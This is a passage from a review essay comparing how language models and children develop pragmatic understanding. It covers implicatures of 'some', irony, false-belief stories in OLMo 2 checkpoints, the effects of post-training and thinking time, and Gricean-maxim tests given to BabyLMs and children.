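Absolute thresholds are also biased. If two tasks start to improve at the same moment, but one ends up at 95 percent and the other at 82, the first will usually pass 80 percent much sooner because it is easier. An order based on an absolute threshold therefore mixes up when a model learns a task with how well it eventually learns it. Liu and colleagues added to this bias by placing all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of the order. So the high correlations may partly show that the same tasks are hard for different models,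 which is the weakest of the claims people make about sequences. The relative thresholds remove most of this effect, and a good part of the agreement between the models' orders disappears too.

The choice of threshold would matter even more for pragmatic abilities, since the tests differ so much. An accuracy of 60 percent is 10 points above guessing on a yes-or-no question about "some", and 35 points above guessing on an irony story with four options. With one fixed threshold for both, irony could seem to come later just because its test has more wrong answers.

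### Skills made of other skills

The composite tasks come closer to testing whether one skill depends on another. If a model has to find a verb's "-ing" form before capitalizing it, it shouldn't learn to produce "RUNNING" before "running". In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both.

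Seventy-one percent is less than one would expect if composites really needed their parts. The exceptions may reflect the tests more than the models. All three complete reversals involved finding a first letter, and Liu and colleagues' example for that simple task is a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), while their composites use single words. The simple task may therefore have had harder items. The successes aren't all convincing either. Composites that required a model to spell a word backwards mostly stayed at zero throughout training, and tasks that a model never learned could not have come before their parts.

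The argument about counting steps applies here too. Although the experimenters built the steps themselves, the number of steps usually, but not always, predicts the order in which skills appear. It should be a less reliable predictor for irony, because nobody agrees on which steps irony involves.

None of the 91 tasks was pragmatic. The closest ones test whether a model can tell who "she" refers to in "Alice told Bob that she would be late", or which facts a short passage contains. One logic item uses the word "some", but only its literal meaning matters for deciding whether "Some robots cannot move" negates "All robots can move". Liu and colleagues could also predict many composite learning curves from the models' internal representations, but it is unknown whether that would work for implicature.

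### False beliefs in OLMo 2

Theory of mind is the skill closest to pragmatics that researchers have tracked in detail through pretraining. Psychologists usually test it with a false-belief story. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The test asks where David will look for the wine, and the right answer is the garage. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is the fridge.

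Young children find false beliefs harder. In the original experiment by Wimmer and Perner (1983), none of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds. Children who fail typically say where the object really is.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 models of four sizes on 192 belief stories, at 50 checkpoints per size. Grammatical skill appeared long before success on the belief stories. The seven-billion-parameter model passed 80 percent on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on the stories. For comparison, an English-speaking child hears about 100 million words by the age of 12.

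Half of the stories ended with "David thinks the wine is in the…" and half with "David goes to get the wine from the…". Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of pretraining. The last two rows, calculated from the others, show how much more often a model named the old place when David hadn't seen the move than when he had. A model whose answers didn't depend on what David saw would score zero on these rows.

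| | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| Effect of what David saw, "goes to get" | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |
| Effect of what David saw, "thinks" | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |

The two larger models did much better on false beliefs than the two smaller ones, and worse on true beliefs. They got the false-belief stories right and the true-belief stories wrong, the reverse of the classic pattern in children. Adults also find the true-belief stories slightly harder, according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, but the difference is much smaller.

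The seven-billion-parameter model resembles a three-year-old when the story ends with "goes to get", because it gives the wine's current location almost regardless of what David saw. When the story ends with "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gives the old location most of the time, whether or not David saw the move. Its 94 percent score on false beliefs therefore mostly reflects a bias toward the old location, which is the correct answer in those stories.

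The last two rows better show whether models track David's knowledge. With "goes to get", this ability grows steadily with size. With "thinks", it is smaller in the two largest models and rises unevenly. So the larger models got better at following who had seen what, but the word "thinks" hid much of the improvement.

### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain this in pragmatic terms. If someone tells you that Alex thinks Bo went to the store, you may suspect that Bo didn't go, since a speaker who knew he had gone would more naturally have said "Alex knows". You infer from the weaker word that the stronger one doesn't apply, much as "some" suggests "not all". Linguists call this case an antipresupposition because the stronger word, "knows", takes for granted the information it would have added, namely that Bo went.

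People mostly use "thinks" when a belief might be wrong, so a model trained on their writing could learn to expect a false belief whenever the word appears. That would help when David's belief is false and hurt when it is true. If this explanation is right, OLMo 2 lost points on an easy test because it had learned what "thinks" usually implies.

To check that the word "thinks" was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the average difference in the post-trained seven-billion-parameter model's internal activity between matched "thinks" and "goes to get" stories. Adding this difference while the model read a "goes to get" story made its answers about false beliefs better and its answers about true beliefs worse. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that whatever the model encodes about "thinks" drives its answers, but it doesn't show where the association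 came from. The model could have learned it from ordinary uses of the word, or from the many published stories in which a character looks for an object in the wrong place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept that distinguishing between these explanations would require a model trained on text without such stories.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same stories and also found that the effect of "thinks" appears late in pretraining. In their most telling test, they asked about Marta instead of David. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows it is in the fridge. Yet when the story ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the…", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the garage. A person who reasoned about why the speaker had said "thinks" would not infer here that her belief is false.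 The model seems to have learned the word's usual effect but not when it applies.

Rivière and colleagues also asked whether simpler abilities came first, and the results were mixed. The 13-billion-parameter model could report where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it did well on false beliefs. But it never learned to say who had put the wine in the garage and kept favouring Marta, even though what David should believe depended partly on that fact. Either the model judged David's belief without using a fact that the reasoning seems to require, or it had the fact and couldn't produce it when asked. Either possibility makes it harder to infer that one ability depends on another from the order in which a model passes tests.

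The same experiment shows that comparing models by size can be misleading. Pythia models stayed at chance at every size tested, which Rivière and colleagues attribute to their being trained on at most about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2. The smallest OLMo 2 model also failed, despite its much larger training set. A researcher would therefore conclude that size makes no difference to false-belief reasoning if they tested only Pythia, but a large difference if they tested only OLMo 2.

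### Checkpoint studies of implicature and irony

No published study seems to have followed relevance implicature, the implicature of "some" and irony through the checkpoints of a single pretraining run, though several come close.

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares finished base models with their post-trained versions. It tests no models partway through pretraining, although its subtitle refers to tracing the emergence of pragmatic competence. Its test also doesn't separate irony from indirect speech. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) infers that sensitivity to relevance emerges with more training data, but its evidence comes from comparing different models.

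*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of scalar meaning. It concerns phrases such as "let alone" and "much less". For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. A model could guess this from knowing about rocks, so Scivetti and colleagues measured how much more strongly it preferred the right conclusion after "let alone" than after "or". Models learned the grammar of these phrases early and their meaning much later, at about the time they improved on a test of world knowledge. Early in training, their conclusions often reflected what is typical of rocks more than what the sentence meant.

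The results on "let alone" are a useful precedent because understanding a relevance implicature such as "I have to work" also requires world knowledge. But the meaning of "let alone" is part of the phrase itself, and a speaker can't take it back the way they can take back the "not all" implied by "some". The results therefore provide little evidence about when a model would start to interpret "some" as "some but not all".

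Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, similarly report that Pythia models begin to learn word forms within about 100 million tokens, while word meanings start to settle only after a billion. But they measured the learning of forms by whether the model preferred the correct one, and the learning of meanings by how closely a word's internal representation resembled its final state. The second measure is relative, so the gap could again partly reflect where the thresholds were set.

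At the other extreme of scale, some researchers train "BabyLMs" on amounts of text that a child might plausibly hear. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes one trained on dialogue and tested at 19 checkpoints. It improved steadily only on a test made of dialogue, and on several others it stagnated or got worse. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) studied grammar in another BabyLM, which has public checkpoints from one million to 100 million tokens, so anyone could test it on implicature at each one. Its scores might well stay flat, since every model of this scale that Scivetti and colleagues tested failed on meaning.

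OLMo 2 is a better candidate. Yu and colleagues repeated Ruis and colleagues' yes-or-no implicature test on its base models, which scored between 70 and 76 percent, compared with 58 percent for GPT-3. The models must have acquired whatever produces those scores before post-training, and their checkpoints are public. Researchers could run the same items, along with tests of "some" and irony, on the 50 checkpoints per size that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used for false-belief tests. They would have to compare probabilities instead of asking questions, because early checkpoints can't follow instructions, and set each test's pass mark relative to chance. Adding ad hoc implicature and word learning by exclusion, which Wilson and Katsos tested alongside "some" in children, would raise the number of possible orders from six to 120.

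## Effects of post-training and thinking time on how models read implied meaning

Two recent experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, post-training made models much better at explaining what speakers mean. In the other, post-training and thinking made many models take "some" more literally.

### Explaining a speaker's choice of words

Yu and colleagues gave 22 models short dialogues with two possible replies that mean much the same thing but come across differently. In one dialogue, someone asks a colleague on a Friday whether he is going to the gym. The colleague either says he has been slacking off and needs to catch up, or asks, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain in a paragraph what the speaker intended by one of the replies and why someone might prefer it to the other.

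GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each, based on scenarios from two older tests. Three annotators checked the resulting 1,298 items and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each item gave two questions, one per reply, or 1,300 in total. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, then scored every explanation from 1 to 10 by how well it matched the reference.

Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the later stage won.

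| Model | Fine-tuned against base | Preference-tuned against fine-tuned | Preference-tuned against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 73 | 80 | 89 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 72 | 77 | 90 |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43 | 92 | 86 |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 68 | 55 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74 | 68 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61 | 90 | 89 |

Post-training clearly helps on this test, although fine-tuning alone made the largest OLMo-2 model slightly worse. Model size mattered less than post-training. The Llama base model with 70 billion parameters beat the one with eight billion, which was trained on the same text, by 66 to 34. The preference-tuned version of the smaller model beat its own base version by 84 to 16.

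GPT-4.1 graded leniently, so a score of 6 does not necessarily show a fair grasp of what speakers mean. In one story, Callie arrives two hours late for a dinner party. Jason tells her how glad he is that she could fit them into her busy schedule, and she replies that it's a good thing she is fashionably late. The smallest OLMo-2 base model said she was expressing gratitude. GPT-4.1 noted that this missed the irony but still gave the answer 5 out of 10. The averages also leave out incoherent answers, which probably inflates the base models' scores most.

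The references have problems too. GPT-4o wrote the reference for the story about a pupil who does badly on her entrance exam and whose teacher calls her "really sharp". This is the irony item that GPT-4o always got wrong in Sato and colleagues' tests. In the new version, someone replies to the teacher that the girl will fit right in with some guidance. The reference describes the reply as affirming her strengths and doesn't mention that the teacher may have been sarcastic. Llama's larger base model got 10 out of 10 for a similar explanation.

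A model judge can also be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that such judges favour answers from their own model family. None of the models in the table comes from OpenAI, so GPT-4.1 could not favour its own family, but it may have preferred explanations that sounded like GPT-4o's references. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested preferred longer answers, although GPT-4o was better at penalizing padding. As a check, two trained annotators rated 150 of the explanations. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4.1's at about 0.85 for base and fine-tuned models and 0.65 for preference-tuned ones. These correlations are high enough to trust the direction of the results, but not the exact scores.

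It is less clear that post-training helped the models *understand* more. Chinese children could recognize ironic criticism years before they could explain it, and a base model hasn't been trained to explain things on request, so some of the gain from post-training probably comes from writing better explanations. The items also include irony, indirect speech and humour but aren't labelled by type, so we can't tell from the scores whether one ability improved before another. The scores are consistent with Ruis and colleagues' finding that the kind of fine-tuning strongly affects performance on implicature.

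### Changing only the amount of thinking

Kou and colleagues, in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured which reading a model chooses rather than how well it explains one. They kept each model's parameters fixed and varied only how much it thought before answering. Thinking was either off, limited to a set number of tokens, or "natural", meaning the model stopped on its own or at 8,192 tokens.

In a typical item, the model reads that a speaker said "Some boys play" and has to decide if the speaker thinks that not all of them do. Answering "yes" counts as pragmatic and "no" as literal. Items with "or" work the same way, except that the implicature is "not both". If R is the percentage of answers that take the pragmatic reading, the effect of thinking is

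ΔR = R(natural thinking) − R(no thinking).

For indirect replies, such as "I wore gloves" in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?", only the pragmatic reading is correct, so R equals accuracy.

Theories of human understanding lead to opposite predictions about how more thinking affects models. On one view, drawing an implicature takes effort. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" because "some" implies "not all" take longer to answer than those who accept it, and adults reject it less often when hurried. If models are similar, more thinking should produce more pragmatic readings. On the other view, "not all" comes to mind automatically, and listeners cancel it if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. More thinking could therefore produce fewer pragmatic readings.

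Thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic readings by 28 percentage points for "some" and 36 for "or". Of the 40 open models Kou and colleagues tested, 30 moved significantly towards the literal reading of at least one of the two words. Four moved the other way, one became more literal in only one answer format, and five showed no significant change.

The table gives ΔR in percentage points for some of the models. For GPT-5 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, it compares the highest effort setting with the lowest. The last two columns come from a different question format.

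| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect replies | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 | not run | not run |
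| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

Most of the table's gains on indirect replies are too small to rule out chance. Other tests give stronger evidence that thinking helps when the meaning depends on context. Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on another set of indirect answers and 10.7 on figurative language. None of the 14 models tested on that set of indirect answers got significantly worse.

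The gains aren't universal, though. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues limited Qwen3 models to 512 tokens of thinking and asked them whether an interpretation of an indirect reply was true. Accuracy rose from 71 to 77 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model but fell from 67 to 53 percent in the 14-billion-parameter model.

The effect of thinking also depended on the pair of weaker and stronger words. For pairs like "good" and "excellent", Qwen3-8B drew the implicature 10.4 percent of the time with thinking and 4.9 percent without. So thinking made the model more literal about scalar implicature only for words that also appear in logic exercises.

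The figurative items were metaphors, so these results don't show how thinking affects how well models understand irony. Thinking may not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared nine models on three theory-of-mind tests and found that reasoning models didn't consistently do better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Limiting the length of their reasoning reduced the failures.

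### How much of the shift comes from the questions

If a model starts answering "no" more often, it will look more literal on the "Some boys play" items, however it interprets "some". To check for this, Kou and colleagues reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer. Thinking then raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings by 22.7 points, from almost zero, so part of its 28-point fall must be a drift towards "no". GPT-5 showed no such drift. When the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, more reasoning effort made GPT-5 answer "yes" more often, which should have raised its pragmatic score.

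The three-option format avoids "yes" and "no" as labels. The model has to assume that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is true, then decide whether "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Of the 24 models that took the full version, 21 interpreted "some" or "or" more literally with thinking.

However, the new question is about what must be true, and a careful adult could reasonably answer that either is possible. The shift toward literal answers in this format could therefore partly reflect sound logic.

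Some of the yes-or-no items are also odd. In one, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes it is false that some teenagers criticize Guy. The answer that counts as pragmatic is presumably "yes", because "some but not all" conflicts with "all". Few people would answer that way, and Qwen3 sensibly answers "no" after reasoning. Opposite effects can also be lost in an average. In Qwen3.8-27B, thinking lowered the pragmatic reading of "some" by 60 points when both sentences in a pair were negated, and raised it by 56 points when only the first was.

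Even so, the literal shift is hard to dismiss, because it appears in many unrelated models. In Qwen3-8B, it was at least as large on sets of 300 items per word as on the smaller sets, and it also appeared on German and Chinese translations. The exact size of the shift in points means much less, since it depends on the wording and the mix of items.

Question format also explains some of the exceptions. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic in the yes-or-no format but more literal in the three-option one. Much of the apparent rise came from a general shift towards answering "yes", because thinking also made Claude answer "yes" more often when it wasn't shown the speaker's sentence. Thinking increased DeepSeek-V4's pragmatic readings of "some" by 9 points in the Pro version and 17 in Flash, but both were tested only in the yes-or-no format, so it is unclear whether this result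 would also reverse with three options.

### Cutting the reasoning at successive points

To find out when a model's answer changes, Kou and colleagues cut off its complete reasoning for an item after a certain number of tokens, from none to 2,048, and made it answer from what was left. With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B read "some" pragmatically 35.8 percent of the time. The rate rose to 52.0 percent after the first 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1 percent by the end.

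The model's reasoning about "Some elephants are mammals" shows how this can happen. It starts from the fact that all elephants are mammals, reaches the conclusion that the sentence is technically correct, and then returns several times to whether a correct sentence is also a good description. The model's answer can depend on where the reasoning stops.

Kou and colleagues summarize the pattern as "entertain, then cancel". In 67 percent of Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces for "some", the model gave the pragmatic answer at an early cut and the literal answer at the end. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pragmatic answer at any one of up to eight cuts was enough, so a model that merely wavered would often be counted. The average curve is better evidence, since random wavering wouldn't bring it close to zero.

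Not every model shows the early rise, either. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed only the later fall, and Skywork-OR1 dropped within the first 32 tokens and then stayed flat. The trigger for the change is also unclear. Words such as "technically" came before the change in only 21 percent of the traces that switched, and appeared in 39 percent of those that didn't.

For models with an early rise in pragmatic readings, whether thinking makes them more literal depends on how long they think. Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings of "some" were 37 points higher with a limit of 128 thinking tokens than with no thinking, but 22 points lower with a limit of 1,024. An experiment that compared only no thinking with brief thinking would have found the opposite of the main result.

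### From base model to reasoning model

Training can change how a model reads implied meaning even when the model doesn't think before answering. Kou and colleagues tested successive versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3, giving each one four worked examples and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. The table shows the percentage of pragmatic readings, which for indirect replies is the percentage correct.

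| Stage of OLMo-3 | "Some" | "Or" | Pairs like "good" and "excellent" | Indirect replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.6 | 74.7 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning | 39.7 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 76.8 |
| After preference tuning | 53.8 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 75.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 42.4 | 4.4 | 74.7 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning nearly halved the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" and improved accuracy on indirect replies by about 10 points. It also nearly eliminated the implicature from "good" to "not excellent", whereas thinking made that implicature slightly more common in Qwen3-8B. The scores for "some" and "or" come from only about 30 items each, so the drop for "some" amounts to roughly ten items.

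The model's answers without thinking became more literal during post-training, so thinking had less effect on them. Thinking lowered the pragmatic reading of "some" by 32 points after preference tuning, but by less than 3 points at the end of reinforcement learning.

Other models changed at different stages, or in the other direction. In Tülu-3, a post-trained version of Llama, the rate of pragmatic readings of "some" fell from 46 to 14 percent with preference tuning. When developers skipped the fine-tuning on reasoning and applied reinforcement learning in maths directly to OLMo-3's base model, this rate stayed at 78 percent. Learning from written-out reasoning doesn't always make a model more literal. In the clearest exception, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 read "some" pragmatically 86 percent of the time without thinking, compared with 41 percent for its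 base model.

The effect of reasoning may depend on what the model reasons about. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained models on explicit reasoning about correct and incorrect interpretations, and their accuracy on implied meaning improved by 11 percent. *PragReST* (2026) trains a model on its own comparisons between what a speaker said and what the speaker could have said instead, which reduced errors from reading too literally. When Kou and colleagues tested a model trained this way, it read "some" pragmatically 19 percent of the time after thinking, while the ordinary Qwen3-8B never did.

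The two main experiments tested some of the same models, which makes their disagreement easier to interpret. Preference tuning made the smaller Tülu-3 model better at explaining speakers' intentions, with Yu and colleagues' judge preferring it to the fine-tuned version 68 percent of the time. But the same step also largely stopped the model from reading "some" as "not all". Preference tuning therefore appears to make the model more pragmatic on one test and less pragmatic on the other. Both results are correct for the ability tested, which is a good reason not to treat pragmatic competence as a single quantity.

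### The opposite direction from children

Young children often accept "some" where "all" is true, and they move from this literal reading to the pragmatic one as they get older. OLMo-3 instead moved toward the literal reading during post-training.

This is a more serious problem for the parallel than if two abilities had merely emerged in a different order. If post-training corresponded to later childhood, the model's progress on indirect replies would look normal, but its reading of "some" would be developing backwards. Thinking has a similar effect in most of the open models, which become more literal when they use it. Adults, by contrast, become more literal under time pressure.

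Kou and colleagues considered whether the parallel could still hold if thinking amplifies whatever a model is already good at, making weak models more literal and strong ones more pragmatic. Before running the main experiments, they recorded their prediction that thinking would have a negative effect in small models and a positive effect in some models with at least 32 billion parameters.

The predicted reversal did not appear in the Qwen3 models. On the larger sets of items, thinking lowered the pragmatic reading of "some" by 50 points in the model with 4 billion parameters, 38 with 8 billion, 23 with 14 billion and 56 with 32 billion. The three smaller models learned from bigger models' outputs and the largest was trained differently, so size may not explain why the drop grew again at 32 billion. But pairs of OLMo-3 and gpt-oss models, in which both sizes had the same kind of training,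 didn't show the reversal either.

### Preference or ability

The literal reading of "some" isn't wrong, so a model that chooses it may still be able to infer "not all". If so, the models would only be changing a preference, not gaining an ability as children do.

This reply is at least partly right about the effect of thinking, because the model's parameters are the same whether it thinks or not. Whatever lets it give the pragmatic reading with thinking off is still there when thinking is on.

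Short prompts can also restore the pragmatic readings that models lose when they think before answering. Kou and colleagues began some models' reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then read "some" pragmatically 45 percent of the time, up from 1 percent with ordinary thinking and slightly above its 40 percent without thinking. A sentence of the same length about careful reasoning raised the rate to only 12 percent, and one about checking what the words strictly entail raised it to 5 percent. In Qwen3-8B, however, the sentence about intent reversed less than half of the drop caused by thinking.

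Models can also have the opposite bias. In *Born Pragmatic, Trained to Hallucinate?*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on more than 3,000 examples and found that they often read too much into text they should have taken literally. Training on human feedback made this worse, but strict instructions reversed it. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were able to read literally but had learned a habit of over-reading.

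The same argument is weaker for post-training, which changes the parameters and so could erase an ability. But OLMo-3 partly recovered after preference tuning, from 40 to 54 percent, which suggests that fine-tuning on reasoning hadn't erased this ability.

But if literal answers don't show that a model lacks an ability, they don't show that a child lacks it either. The five-year-olds in Mognon and colleagues' review who accepted "some" still preferred "all" when they could compare the two sentences. So the parallel with children clearly fails for the reading that learners choose, but it may still hold for ability. To find out, researchers need cases in which one reading is better than the other.

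Kou and colleagues built such cases by varying what the speaker knows. If a speaker has checked every object and says that some have a certain property, "some" is misleading when all of them do. If she has checked only a few, the word is fine. A panel of annotators agreed with this in all 24 scenarios they judged. A listener who follows Grice's reasoning should treat the two situations very differently, but the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with thinking, treated them almost alike, with a gap of only 4 percentage points.

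This suggests that many pragmatic readings of "some" weren't inferences about the speaker. Models tested by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues often accepted "not all" without seeing what the speaker had said. When Kou and colleagues repeated that test, Qwen3-8B without thinking accepted "not all" every time. If the speaker then cancelled the implicature, for example by adding that they all do it now, the model became less confident in "not all" in only 46 percent of cases. With natural thinking, it accepted "not all" 65 percent of the time but responded to the cancellation in 94 percent of cases. This shows that thinking made the model respond more to what the speaker said, although noticing the word "all" is hardly a test of pragmatics. Some of the drop in acceptance may have come from losing a habit of associating "some" with "not all".

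That explanation doesn't work for the larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters. At low effort, it was sensitive to what the speaker knew, with a gap of 84 points between the two situations, but at high effort the gap shrank to 62.5 points. The model had the ability but used it less when it thought longer, in cases where the annotators agreed on which reading was better.

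## Studies that give children and language models the same tests

Giving children and models the same questions avoids having to compare results from different tests. No published study seems to have done this for relevance, "some" and irony together, but a few have done it for related abilities.

### Spotting the silly answer

The most useful of these for the question of order is *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, by Raha Askari and colleagues. They started from a 1996 experiment by Surian, Baron-Cohen and van der Lely, who played children tape recordings of three puppets. One puppet asked a question, the other two answered, and the child said which answer was silly. Five questions tested each of five norms. Four of the norms come from Grice's maxims, with Quantity split in two, and the fifth is politeness, which Grice mentioned but left off his list. In these examples, the silly answer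 comes second:

- Be informative: "How do you prefer your tea?" "With milk", or "In a cup".
- Avoid redundancy: "Who is your best friend?" John, who "goes to my school", or Peter, who "wears clothes".
- Be truthful: "Where do you live?" In London, or on the moon.
- Be relevant: "What games do you know?" Football, or "I know your name".
- Be polite: "Do you like my dress?" "It's pretty", or "I hate it".

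Twenty-five questions are too few to test a model well, so Askari and colleagues had GPT-4 write more in the same style and corrected them by hand, which produced 2,250 items, 450 for each norm. They tested four kinds of small model (GPT-2, Baby Llama, LTG-BERT and RoBERTa). Each had one version trained on at most 10 million words and another on at most 100 million, roughly what a child hears by age 12. They also tested OLMo-1B, which has one billion parameters and was trained on three trillion tokens.

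Askari and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of asking the models for the silly one. An answer's score is the average log probability of its tokens, given the question:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token *i* | question, earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. A model got an item right if the sensible answer had the higher score. (LTG-BERT and RoBERTa fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, so for them the calculation hides tokens and uses the words on both sides.)

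The table shows the average percentage of correct answers and, in parentheses, each norm's rank from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest). The children are the eight typically developing six- to seven-year-olds from the 1996 experiment.

| Norm | Four models, up to 10 million words | Four models, up to 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 48 (2) | 58 (1) | 76 (2) | 58 (1) |
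| Avoid redundancy | 47 (1) | 59 (2) | 83 (3.5) | 78 (2) |
| Be truthful | 69 (5) | 74 (5) | 83 (3.5) | 100 (4.5) |
| Be relevant | 61 (3) | 70 (4) | 84 (5) | 100 (4.5) |
| Be polite | 63 (4) | 64 (3) | 67 (1) | 93 (3) |

The small models did much worse than the children overall. OLMo-1B did better than the children on the two Quantity norms and worse on the other three, especially politeness. Askari and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the small models "mirrored the relative ordering of difficulty" in children.

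### How close the two orders are

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. With five ranks the average rank is 3, so the formula is

ρ = Σ(x − 3)(y − 3) / √[Σ(x − 3)² × Σ(y − 3)²],

where x is a norm's rank among the children and y its rank among the models. For the models with up to 100 million words, the top of the fraction is 4 + 1 + 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 9.5 and the bottom is √(9.5 × 10) = 9.75, so ρ is 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.72 for the models with up to 10 million words and 0.55 for OLMo-1B.

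The result looks developmental because the models' order is most similar to the children's when the amount of training text is closest to what a child hears, and becomes less similar when the training text is 30,000 times larger.

The rise from 0.72 to 0.97 is very fragile, though, because it comes from two pairs of norms swapping places. In the models with less data, the members of each pair are only one or two points apart, and one point is four or five items out of 450. Averaging the models first also hides how much they differ. When each model is compared with the children separately, the average correlation falls from 0.82 for the versions with less data to 0.76 for the versions with more.

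With only five norms, chance can also produce a high correlation. Because the children tied on truthfulness and relevance, two of the 120 possible orders give the maximum correlation of 0.97. A model that ranked the norms at random would match the children that well one time in 60. It would reach 0.72 one time in 12, and OLMo-1B's 0.55 one time in six. A one-in-60 match is fairly impressive, but it is the best of three comparisons, and two of the five norms are halves of the same maxim.

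The children's order is uncertain too. Eight children each answered five questions per norm, giving 40 answers for each. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 42 to 71 percent for informativeness, 62 to 88 for redundancy, 80 to 97 for politeness, and 91 to 100 for truthfulness and relevance. The real intervals are probably wider, because answers from one child tend to resemble each other. The children gave only three wrong answers on politeness. If those three had been right and one answer each on truthfulness and relevance had been wrong, a change of five answers out of 200, the correlation would have dropped from 0.97 to 0.67.

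### Other children and adults on the same test

Testing a second group of children is a better check than any calculation about the first. In *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults*, Okanda, Asada and colleagues (2015) gave a revised Japanese version of the test to about 60 children aged four to six and to 21 adults. They first tried the items on other adults and dropped the ones that didn't work. They also recorded every answer in a neutral voice so that the tone wouldn't reveal which one was silly.

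Their six-year-olds found redundancy hardest, followed by politeness, informativeness, truthfulness and relevance. This order correlates at 0.67 with that of the eight earlier children, compared with 0.97 for the models trained on up to 100 million words. The 0.97 is probably partly luck, because it is implausible that these models are more like English-speaking children than Japanese children are.

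The next table gives the rank correlations between the models and all three groups of people.

| Models | Eight children aged 6–7 | Japanese six-year-olds | Japanese adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million words | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Up to 100 million words | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

With more training text, the correlation with the adults' scores rises steadily, while the correlation with the Japanese six-year-olds' scores hardly changes. Much of the rise comes from politeness, the norm on which both the adults and OLMo-1B scored lowest. Some of the adults explained that it can be kinder to tell a friend the truth about unsuitable clothes, while children said that their teachers had told them not to be rude. OLMo-1B's low politeness score may therefore reflect how adults write more than a missing ability. The adult column is also weak evidence because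 the adults were nearly perfect on three of the norms, and informativeness is only one answer away from the two norms above it.

The order of difficulty among children also changes with the language and the items. In *Bilingualism Accentuates Children's Conversational Understanding* (Siegal, Surian and colleagues, 2010), redundancy was hardest for most groups of children in Italy. But truthfulness, the easiest norm for the small models, was hardest for Japanese children and for children in England who spoke both English and Japanese. Okanda and colleagues suspect that unsuitable items caused the Japanese result, because it disappeared in their revised version of the test.

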